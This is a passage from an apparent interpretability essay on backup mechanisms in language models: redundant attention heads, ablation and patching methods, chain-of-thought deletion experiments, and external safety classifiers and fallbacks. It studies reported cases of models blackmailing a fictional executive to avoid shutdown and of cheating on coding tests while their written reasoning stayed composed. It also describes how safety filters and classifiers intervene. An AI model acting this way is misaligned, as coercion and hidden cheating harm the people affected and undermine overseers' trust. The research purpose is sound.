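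Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In eleven of twelve further tests in GPT-2 small, the score agreed with the repair that individual heads carried, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

### How the intact model could hide a backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that a backup can be undetectable in the intact model by the usual measurements. Let q be the contribution of the primary heads, which is 1 when they are present and 0 when they are removed. A backup has activation b, and an irrelevant component has activation n. Both activations are 1, and the score for the right answer is:

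score = q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact model q is 1, so the score is 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup or adjusting it slightly therefore changes nothing. The same is true of the irrelevant component, which doesn't appear in the formula. The two have the same activation, ablation effect and influence on the output, so no method that relies only on these facts can tell them apart. Once the primary heads are removed, the score equals b, so the answer depends entirely on the backup.

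The proof shows only that such a network is possible. The backups in GPT-2 small are much easier to find, using two measurements the proof does not cover. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers identifies the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 without removing anything, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96.

The formula also shows that "dormant" can mean either inactive or active without effect. The backup is dormant only in the second sense, because its activation is 1 throughout but makes no difference to the score while the primary heads are working. An experimenter who removed the primary heads and froze the backup at its original activation would still get a score of 1, and could wrongly conclude that both routes had produced the original answer. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter would need to freeze the backup's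 contribution, (1 − q) × b, which was 0 on the original run.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues (October 2026) argue that compensation is a "standing coefficient", a fixed relation between components that is already present in the intact model. On this view, ablation reveals the relation without activating anything. Testing this requires more than two conditions, because comparing the intact model with a single ablated one cannot distinguish a switch from a gradual response.

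Their true and false statements came in pairs that differed only in the attribute asserted. The one or two neurons behind much of each model's verdict, which they call the core, take different activations for the two statements. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a series of values, which they describe by a dose λ:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the current statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner activation minus the current one. At λ = 1 the neuron's activation is unchanged. At λ = 0 it is set to the midpoint, so it carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given. At λ = −1 it takes the value it would have on the partner statement.

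Every ordinary ablation also applies a dose, λ, that the experimenter did not choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = −2, a stronger signal of falsity than the false statement itself produces. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = 2, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. Replacing an activation with its average is safer, but the doses are still uneven. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, λ fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs. Uneven doses like these may explain some of the variability that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair.

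Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component supported the right verdict at each dose. They swapped its activation for the one it would have on the partner statement and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, this contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay.

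A counterweight with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.4 contributes 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 at λ = 1, so it opposes the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.1, and at λ = −1 it contributes 0.5, so it supports the verdict in both cases. Own and γ stay the same throughout, but someone who saw only the intact model and an ablation at λ = 0 might think the component had switched on to help, because its contribution rises from −0.3 to 0.1.

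The researchers tested four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and found that 68 of 81 later components had a γ reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They fitted the lines at three doses, then tested them at two intermediate doses, where the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. They could also partly predict the size of γ from the network's weights, which suggests that γ is a property of the network and not a product of the experiment.

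Many counterweights never support the verdict in this range. The one featured for Qwen has own ≈ −1.78 and γ ≈ −1.16, so even at λ = −1 it contributes about −0.62, and it appears to help only because it opposes the verdict less strongly.

The law comes only from one task, read at a single token, and from components that the researchers selected because their outputs favour or disfavour words to do with truth and falsity. Other components may divide differently between counterweights and relays. The response levels off beyond λ = −1, and even inside the range, a gentle curve predicted the intermediate doses better than the straight line did. The difference matters little for the question of dormancy, since a smooth response of either shape counts against a sudden switch.

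### The heads that both studies measured

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the missing-name circuit in GPT-2 small. They shifted the outputs of two name movers in layer 9 towards the values those heads would have produced if the two names were swapped. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The head that suppresses copying had by far the largest coefficient in magnitude (γ = −0.89). The backup name movers that followed the law had γ between −0.02 and −0.13.

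These heads can have a negative γ and still support the right name. A head with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.2 at λ = 0, so its support is always positive and grows as the name movers' signal weakens. That would fit the rise from 0.57 to 1.68 in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

Ahmad and colleagues could test six of the eight backups in that study, among ten heads in total. Four of the six followed the law, but heads 1 and 6 of layer 10 showed no measurable response. This is a problem for both accounts, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses head 6 as its example of a dormant backup and reports that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal. Two differences between the experiments might explain the mismatch. One set the name movers to zero, while the other gave them the signal for the wrong name. One measured only what the head added directly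 to the answer, while the other included the reactions of later heads. Until someone measures head 6 in both ways, it is unclear whether it has a standing response, switches on or does neither.

The remaining two backups are in layer 9. Two of the name movers are in the same layer, so they run in parallel with these backups, and the third is in layer 10. Removing the name movers therefore cannot change what the two backups output. If the backups matter more after the removal, the rest of the network must be using the same output differently, as in the proof.

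*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides the best evidence on whether the backups switch on. In a further experiment, the name movers' output was reduced in four equal steps. The average size of the backups' output, relative to the intact model, rose by almost the same amount each time, from 1 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150. The output of a component like Black would have stayed at 1 until some point and then jumped. An average over eight heads and many prompts could hide sudden jumps at different points, but the simplest reading is the gradual response that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

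*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) also found regularity in this circuit. It measured how much one component's effect depends on others, and these interactions had consistent signs and sizes among heads with the same function. But they almost vanished with a different choice of altered prompt, so an experiment that finds no interaction between a reason and a backup may have used the wrong prompts.

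The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* requires that the backups matter more once the name movers are removed, and Ahmad and colleagues require that the relation behind this exist before the removal. A head that contributes a little on ordinary runs, and steadily more as the name movers weaken, meets both requirements. The accounts would conflict over a component that had no link to the name movers in the intact model and responded only to their removal. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such components elsewhere.

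### Taking over and letting go

Whether a component helped to produce the output depends on what it contributed on the original run, at λ = 1, so a standing coefficient isn't enough to show that it helped. The components in this table all have γ = −0.4, and an ablation at λ = 0 raises each one's contribution by 0.4.

| own | Original run (λ = 1) | After ablation (λ = 0) | Role on the original run |
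|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Contributed nothing |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | Opposed the output |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Supported the output |

A repairing component that contributed nothing before it took over fits preemption, and only this kind could count as an intrinsic fink. A component that already supported the output was partly responsible for it. A component that opposed the output was also part of the mechanism that actually ran, and most of its "repair" consists of opposing the output less.

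Whether the repairing components are dormant or already active affects how to use the freezing test. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses whenever its score for refusing is above 0. The danger adds 5, a counterweight responds to the danger by subtracting 3, and everything else together adds 1, for a total of 3. If the experimenter removes the danger, the counterweight stops subtracting, the score falls to 1, and the assistant still refuses. If the experimenter also freezes the counterweight at −3, the score falls to −2 and the assistant gives out the address.

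Nothing was in reserve here, because the 1 point from everything else was there from the start. The danger's net contribution was 2, which the ordinary removal test measures correctly. Freezing inflates it to 5, so the danger would look as if it had preempted a backup. Before freezing a component, the experimenter should therefore find out whether it was promoting or suppressing the output. If it was suppressing the output in response to the candidate reason, it is part of that reason's effect and should be free to change.

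### Patching in both directions

Mueller recommends combining removal with injection, which can find redundant routes without first choosing a primary set. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how to do both with two prompts that differ in one respect. Noising, also called resample ablation, tests whether a component's original activity was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies activity from the original prompt into the run on the altered one to test whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

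Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both directions to classify how components combine. They illustrate this with a toy network in which two heads feed a third component, whose output depends on the type of connection:

| Connection | Both heads active | One head removed | Both removed | Direction that finds both heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
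| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Noising |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Denoising |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Either |

With an OR connection, noising one head doesn't change the output, because the other head is enough. Denoising starts with both heads missing, so restoring either one brings the output from 0 to 1. Connections that only denoising finds are therefore classed as OR, and those that only noising finds as AND. This sorting is approximate, and it misclassifies many ADDER connections if the two searches return very different numbers of connections.

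Most automated searches use noising alone. A search that removes unimportant connections one at a time will discard the first head it tests in an OR pair, because removing it has no effect, and keep the second, because removing that one as well does have an effect. Testing them in the opposite order would reverse the result, so a researcher could report one of two redundant routes as the source of a decision only because the search tested the other one first.

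Chen and colleagues also found that OR connections, which provide the redundant routes in the missing-name circuit, almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND connections usually joined heads with different functions. The redundancy is therefore mostly several routes for the same information, which is poor evidence of a second reason.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR connections. This fits overdetermination better than preemption, because denoising inserts the activity that a component had on the original run. If the privacy rule was already producing the refusal alongside the danger, inserting its recorded activity into a run without either should bring the refusal back. But if the rule was inactive on the original run, inserting its recorded activity would change nothing, so denoising can miss a dormant backup. Conditional co-ablation can find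 it, because it lets the backup activate when the danger is removed.

Used together, they could help to separate the two cases in the shop's assistant. If a component gains importance when the danger is removed, but its original activity cannot restore the refusal, it is a good candidate for a dormant backup. However, a component like the one in the proof, which was active but made no difference, would restore the refusal and so appear to have produced it. The test also needs an altered prompt on which the assistant gives out the address, so the experimenter has to remove both the note and the rule. If the rule is a sentence in the shop's instructions, the experimenter can delete it. If the model learned the rule in training, editing the instructions may not remove it, and the experimenter would have to suppress it inside the network, where other components might compensate.

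## Reasons that reappear in a model's written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, an experimenter can remove a reason by deleting a sentence, without changing the network. It is usually obvious which reason a sentence expresses, but this is seldom true of an attention head. Written reasoning has backups too, though, and some of them restore the deleted reason.

### What a deleted sentence leaves behind

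Suppose the shop's assistant writes three sentences before it answers: the note records a threat, giving out the address could put the customer in danger, and so the right response is to refuse. If an experimenter then deletes only the second sentence, the assistant will presumably still refuse, because the third sentence was written before the deletion and already contains the conclusion.

The experimenter can avoid this by also deleting everything after the second sentence and letting the assistant continue from there. The assistant could then reach a refusal in three ways. It could write the same thought again, since the note is still in the prompt, in which case the original reason has come back. It could write about the privacy rule instead, which would be a backup reason. Or it could refuse without writing down any reason, in which case the text doesn't show which reason led to the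 refusal.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a model still reaches the right answer after an error is put into its reasoning. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning to include an error, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. On school maths problems, 94.5% of the continuations silently ignored the error, 1.6% explicitly corrected it, and 3.9% followed it to a wrong answer. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, 40.9% followed it to a wrong answer. The split between ignored and corrected errors is unreliable because it depended heavily on how the researchers worded their instructions to the model that classified the continuations, whereas the share of wrong answers did not.

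A model that can solve an easy problem in several ways will solve it another way when one step goes wrong, whichever way it used the first time. Jia and Mu conclude that if the model recovers the right answer, the written reasoning "did not causally determine the output", but this doesn't follow. Their results show that backups are better on easy problems, but not that the original step had no effect on the output.

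Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut reasoning short instead of corrupting it. They gave four reasoning models the opening part of their own correct reasoning on a maths problem and made them answer immediately. On average, the models could do without the last 61% to 93% of their steps, depending on the model and the set of problems. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the solutions. Zhai and colleagues say this measures whether the model still needs a step, not whether the step was useless when the model produced it. The models could also still see the problem and always had at least one step, so the result doesn't separate the first step's contribution from what the models could do with the problem alone.

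Some of this redundancy remains when problems are harder or the model is asked to reason concisely. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), the redundant share of the reasoning was 0.58 on easy problems and 0.34 on hard ones, and asking for concise reasoning reduced it from 0.46 to 0.32. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that even when the reasoning is cut off just before the model seems to settle on an answer, the remaining text can be enough for the model to derive the same answer again.

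### Resampling until the thought stays away

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a removal test that accounts for removed thoughts reappearing. It uses a fictional scenario, adapted from earlier work at Anthropic, in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5pm, that only an executive called Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him.

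The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence, they deleted it and everything after it, then had the model write 100 new continuations. Another model sorted the resulting actions into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence of the original reasoning by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Kyle, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

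Macar and colleagues first compared the actions that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important by this measure. But the measure was flawed because a model could omit a thought at one point and write it a few sentences later.

They therefore measured each sentence's resilience, which is the number of removals needed before its content stays away:

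1. Delete the sentence and have the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score, move to the new sentence and repeat.
4. If they are not, stop.

They then recalculated each sentence's importance using only continuations in which the thought never returned. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If p(x) is the probability of action x without the thought and q(x) its probability with the original sentence in place, then:

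D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it doesn't show the direction of a change. If there were only two possible actions, and removing a thought lowered the probability of blackmail from 50% to zero, the divergence would be 0.69 nats.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, the lowest resilience of any category in all four models. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-action example, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points from 50%, in either direction, which chance could easily produce in 100 continuations. Planning sentences took more removals to eliminate, and eliminating them had a larger effect.

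The result for planning needs some caution, because continuations in which the model never writes a plan to blackmail Kyle tend to be ones in which it does something else, whatever made it change course. Selecting them makes planning sentences look more important than they are. The same selection should, if anything, exaggerate the importance of self-preservation sentences too, which makes their tiny effect more striking.

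### From the sentence to the reason

Macar and colleagues infer that the self-preservation sentences work "more as post-hoc rationalizations than causal drivers", which they say challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. Their experiment is good evidence about the sentences, but it never removed the threat to Alex. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, as does an instruction to consider what the situation implies for Alex's ability to keep pursuing its goals. The network processes both before it writes any continuation, and they could influence its choice without appearing in the text.

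If another reason would have produced the same output, deleting a sentence about survival could make no difference even if the sentence accurately reports the reason that moved the model. A low importance score therefore doesn't show whether the sentence is an accurate report or a rationalisation.

The aim of surviving can also remain in sentences that have a different label. In one of the researchers' examples of a planning sentence, the model proposes to expose Kyle's affair "unless he cancels the wipe", in order to prevent the shutdown. If planning sentences matter, some of their influence may come from the reason that the self-preservation sentences express.

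The restricted measure also falls short of a freezing test, because it stops the deleted thought from returning but lets any other thought take its place. In the emails, the system that will replace Alex has different priorities, so a model that had stopped writing about survival might still blackmail Kyle to protect the company's existing strategy. The measured importance of survival would then be low even if survival had been the reason the model acted on in the original run. To test for this, an experimenter could also exclude continuations that mention the strategy, provided the original reasoning had not mentioned it.

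*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines written reasoning as *necessary* if changing it changes the answer, and as *complete* if, once we know the reasoning, also knowing the prompt does little to help us predict the answer. Macar and colleagues tested whether particular sentences were necessary, but we could conclude that self-preservation did not drive the blackmail only if the reasoning were also complete.

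A model's written reasoning is often incomplete. Jia and colleagues studied cases where adding a hint to a question changed a model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of them, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in only 54.3%.

Macar and colleagues also studied 40 questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they found reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices about what to write, and its influence persisted after the hint was gone. So a consideration can affect an answer through reasoning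 that never mentions it, and deleting any one sentence would remove very little of the effect.

A similar blackmail scenario provides more direct evidence. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified a pattern of network activity for each of 171 emotions, using stories Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters experiencing them. An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. In separate coding tests, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning remained composed and methodical.

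This shows that an internal state can change such decisions without leaving a trace in the text. It doesn't show that a concern for survival influenced the four models Macar and colleagues studied. The model was different, desperation is not the same as a reason to survive, and amplifying a state doesn't show what that state did on an ordinary run.

Macar and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling their result a null finding that isn't definitive because their methods don't examine the network's internals. They offer two further arguments. First, inserting extra sentences about self-preservation also had almost no effect. But if the threat in the emails was already influencing the model, one more sentence about it might add nothing. Second, they say a model facing a complicated situation needs to write down its goals and conclusions because it can't do all the necessary computation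 in a single pass through the network. This is plausible for a plan with several stages, but registering that a shutdown is imminent is much simpler, and a single pass could probably do it.

The obvious next experiment is to delete the threat from the emails and keep the affair, the opportunity and the conflict over strategy. Less frequent blackmail would be evidence that the threat mattered. If blackmail did not become rarer, the experimenter would still have to check whether the conflict over strategy had replaced the threat as a reason.

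### Recovery from edited reasoning

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, studied how well models reach the right answer after someone damages their reasoning. They tested nine models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems, having chosen only problems that all the models could solve. They interrupted each model's correct reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

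- Two were meant to be harmless: adding a correct step written by another model, and paraphrasing all the reasoning so far.
- Two added noise: inserting random characters, and substituting a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact, and substituting the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

The model then wrote eight continuations of each altered text, and it counted as robust in that case if at least five reached the right answer. Most models were robust in nearly every case, though the smallest did worse, and early changes reduced robustness more than later ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps in a row.

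The recovery seems to depend mainly on which model continues the reasoning, rather than on the existing text. The researchers also swapped models after an edit made 30% of the way through the reasoning. QwQ-32B, a strong model, was robust on 97.1% of problems when it took over from a very weak one, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own reasoning. The weak model reached only 67.1% when it took over from QwQ, hardly better than the 65.3% with its own. The strong model can apparently solve most of the problems again from the question, so its success after an edit is poor evidence about whether it had used the original step.

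Recovery often leaves signs, like the raised eyebrow in Fischer's example of the voter. Models frequently wrote "Wait" or otherwise expressed doubt soon after a change, and doubt returned to its normal level within about five sentences. The reasoning also tended to grow longer, by more than half in every model that received the Wikipedia paragraph. If the answer is unchanged, an experimenter can therefore look for a burst of doubt or longer reasoning, although the silent recoveries that Jia and Mu found would not show the doubt.

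Paraphrasing, intended as a harmless edit, caused the most consistent fall in accuracy. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style and often stopped sooner. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, compared with 7.6% of those the models wrote after a paraphrase. Experiments on written reasoning therefore need control edits too, such as a paraphrase that keeps the content.

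The source of an edit also matters. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect, but sentences similar in meaning that the model itself had produced at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail. Another model wrote most of the misleading text that von Recum and colleagues used, so some of the recovery they observed may have happened because text that doesn't fit the context is easier to ignore.

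### Patching a step instead of editing it

An experimenter can also keep the words of the reasoning and change the network's activity at those words. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaced activity throughout the written reasoning with activity from a run without reasoning, and measured how much less probable the answer became. This can show that the reasoning affects the answer, but not which thought in it does.

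Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed their test so they could predict the new answer. They gave models lists of facts about invented names and asked questions that required following two to six links. For example, a question might ask for the friend of Dax's teacher. The model would first state who the teacher was, then look up that person's friend.

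For each step, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with one fact changed, so that the step would give a different name. They recorded the network's activity where the model stated the new name, copied it into the corresponding place in the original run, and let the model continue. They counted the step as having carried its content into the answer only if the final answer changed to the one that the new name implied, because a change to any other answer might only mean that the copied activity had disrupted the network.

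In Qwen3-4B, patching at layer 8 produced the predicted answer for 76.9% of steps. Patching random positions did so for 11.3%, and patching after the model had answered never did. The researchers also edited the text of the same steps, replacing the original name with the new one and deleting what followed, which produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. Among matched cases, 111 changed only with the text edit and 14 only with patching. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 percentage points on questions with two links and 6.6 on those with six.

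Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its stated steps. An edited name stays visible for the rest of the run, so the model may follow it just because it is there. But patching may understate the reliance, because it leaves the original name in the text and later reasoning can still draw on activity from layers below the patch. Even when the researchers patched the relevant fact in the prompt and had the model write all its reasoning again, the predicted answer appeared only 83% of the time. Incomplete patches may therefore explain some of the gap between the two methods.

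A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its steps by either measure. With patching, its rate fell from 68.4% on questions with two links to 29.7% on questions with six, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Jia and Mu found that errors had more influence on harder tasks, but difficulty had the opposite effect in this smaller model. The comparison is loose, because Jia and Mu introduced errors into ordinary reasoning, while this experiment traced the use of a name in an artificial task.

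The high rate for text editing also contrasts with the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues observed. The lookup task required short, numbered steps, which left little room to reconsider, and the changed name led to a coherent answer. The long maths solutions in von Recum and colleagues' study gave a model room to check an error and other ways to reach the result. Whether a stated step has a backup seems to depend on the task and the format as well as the model.

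### Counting redundant routes

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and asked for the answer again. When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, only 0.1% of removals changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy cannot explain the most extreme results, such as this one, and describe such reasoning as decoration.

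They recognise that a model with several good routes to an answer would produce the same result, and try to rule this out with a bound on the number of routes, k:

1. Suppose there are k independent routes, each sufficient for the answer.
2. Removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of the routes.
3. The share of steps whose removal changes the answer, N, is therefore at most 1/k.
4. So k is at most 1/N, rounded up.

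For GPT-5.4, N is 0.001, so 1/N is 1,000. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a review, which is absurd. But their inequality gives 1,000 as the maximum, so one or two routes would satisfy it.

The derivation has a deeper problem in its third step. Disrupting half the routes doesn't mean the answer changes half the time. Suppose a review complains about both the acting and the plot. A model writes five steps about the acting and five about the plot, and either set is enough for the answer "negative". Removing any one step leaves the other set intact, so the answer never changes. N is then 0, and 1/N places no limit on k. Two routes are therefore enough to produce a score lower than GPT-5.4's.

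The table applies the formula to four possible pieces of reasoning, each with ten steps.

| Structure | Routes | Removals that change the answer | Bound on k |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route that needs all ten steps | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| One route that needs one step; nine idle steps | 1 | 1 of 10 | 10 |
| Two separate routes of five steps | 2 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Three routes with seven shared steps and one step each of their own | 3 | 7 of 10 | 2 |

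If the routes are fully independent, the bound is true but useless, because N is zero whenever there are two or more routes. If the routes share steps, as lines of reasoning often do, the bound can be false. N counts only the steps that are necessary for the answer, so it indicates very little about the number of routes.

The argument still fails when we average over many reviews. If 999 reviews in 1,000 had two independent routes and the other had a single route that needed every step, N would be 0.1%, assuming the same number of steps for each.

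This experiment also left open a second route to the same answer. The prompt for each removal test contained the original review as well as the remaining steps, so a model that could classify the review directly would not need the reasoning. The test of whether one step alone was enough also included the review. GPT-5.4 passed that test 98.2% of the time, which may mostly show that it can classify reviews. The reasoning may still have played no part in its original answer, but the low score doesn't settle whether it did.

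High scores also need checking. On the same task, 88.3% of removals changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini, but the review and a single step were enough to reproduce the original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between positive and negative would reproduce it about half the time, so something besides reliance on the steps, such as answers the software couldn't read, probably contributed to these results.

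Removing several steps together, as Mueller recommends for network components, is a better way to look for redundancy. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) takes this approach because changing a single step often has no measurable effect. In the review example, removing one step about the acting and one about the plot would disrupt both routes. But the model could still use the review itself, so the test works best on problems the model can't solve without written reasoning.

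Basu and Chakraborty's own results include such a case, in which a model almost always needed its reasoning but rarely needed any single step. Kimi-K2.5 solved about 2% of a set of maths problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first, yet removing a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

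## Filters and fallback systems outside the model

A second route to a model's answer is hard to detect when both routes run through the same network or text. A backup outside the model is easier to study because someone built it as a separate program, decided what would trigger it and usually documented it. It can still make the removal test misleading and leave nobody clearly responsible for what the service did.

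### A filter on the answer

The shop's filter closely resembles a real product from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter for personally identifiable information (PII) that developers can attach to a language model. The filter can check the user's prompt, the model's response or both, and uses machine learning to detect information such as a home address from its context. It doesn't check what the model passes to other software tools.

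The developer chooses what the filter does when it finds an address in a response. "Block" replaces the whole response with a message the developer wrote in advance. "Mask" replaces only the address with a label for the type of information. A third setting leaves the text alone and only reports the detection.

The filter acts only after the model has written a response, so it is a late intervener. The model could have written out the address, and the person asking would still have seen a refusal. The filter's trigger is cruder than Black's, since it would also be set off if the model gave a visitor the shop's own address.

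Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that starts monitoring earlier. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, screens every conversation. When it flags one, a stronger set of classifiers makes the final decision. Anthropic reports that activity indicating a harmful request appears before the model formulates a response.

Of these systems, this one is the most like Black, who watches for a twitch before Jones decides. But Jones's twitch shows which way he is about to decide, while a sign that the request seems harmful does not show what the model is about to do, because the same sign would presumably appear whether the model was about to refuse or comply.

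Some blocks can't be mistaken for the model's own refusal. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers with a zero-data-retention arrangement may receive an error code, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer, when a classifier flags a request as suspicious.

### Handing the request to another model

Several of Anthropic's models run with safety classifiers that can stop a request and have another model answer it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect requests for restricted tasks or harmful outputs. When one flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the service sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

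According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. The user then sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The service blocks some requests instead of switching models, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

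According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the block can come before the model has produced any output or partway through its answer. A block partway through is a late intervention, because the model has already begun to answer. Black does nothing if Jones is going to decide as Black wants, but a classifier that fires on the request takes the decision away from the first model even if that model would have refused. After either kind of block, a different model gives the answer, much as Carla would have launched her own missile if Elizabeth had not.

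Suppose the shop's service has a classifier that detects signs of stalking. Given the note about the threat and the request for the address, the classifier fires, and a second model takes over and refuses. When an experimenter deletes the note, the classifier doesn't fire, and the first model refuses because of the privacy rule. If the two refusals have the same wording, the removal test would show no change, even though the note determined which model answered.

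Other services choose a model before any model starts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks a fast model or a slower reasoning model according to the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and what the user has explicitly asked for. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had begun testing a system that moves sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, one message at a time. These routers are not backups, because they don't need a failure to trigger them. But deleting a reason from the prompt could change which model the router picks, and the experimenter would then be comparing two models as well as two prompts.

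A hand-off can also affect later tests. For about an hour, Anthropic's service keeps a record of which model took over a conversation and may send later requests straight to that model. An experimenter who continues the conversation may therefore be testing the second model without realising it. In Anthropic's apps, the user can also switch back to the first model. If they then ask the first model why it refused, it will be explaining a refusal it didn't make.

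### Bringing a vehicle to a stop

An automated vehicle that can no longer drive safely needs to fall back to what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't complete its trip. The triggers include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and a human driver not responding when asked to take over.

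Under proposed guidance for United Nations rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, how the vehicle stops is expected to depend on the situation and on what the system can do. The vehicle might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking spot. The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months.

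This fallback takes over after the driving system has made many decisions, but a bad decision is not among its listed triggers. Unlike Black, who watches for a contrary choice, it responds when the vehicle loses the ability to drive. The result also differs, since a passenger who wanted to reach the station ends up on the shoulder. The fallback is therefore a backup for keeping people safe but not for completing the trip.

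Waymo (2026) describes a backup for the driving itself. The computing hardware in its cars works like two independent engines that normally run in parallel as one unit. If one develops a fault, the other takes over. An ordinary turn is overdetermined if both engines compute the same steering command and either command would be enough. If they divide the work between them, the turn needs both, and when one fails, the other has to do something new.

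### What counts as the same output

Whether something is a backup depends on what counts as "the same output". Suppose the assistant refused because of the danger, and the shop has set its filter to block addresses and return the sentence "I can't share that information." An experimenter deletes the note, and the model writes out the address.

| What the experimenter compares | With the note | Without the note | Result |
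|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the address gets out | No | No | No change |
| Words on the screen | "I can't share that information." | "I can't share that information." | No change |
| What the model did | Refused | Gave the address | Change |
| Record of the filter | Took no action | Replaced the response | Change |

The first two rows agree only because the shop worded its message like the model's refusal. If the shop had masked addresses instead, the person asking might have read "Her address is" followed by a label. The label would still have hidden the address, but the wording would have revealed that the model had tried to disclose it.

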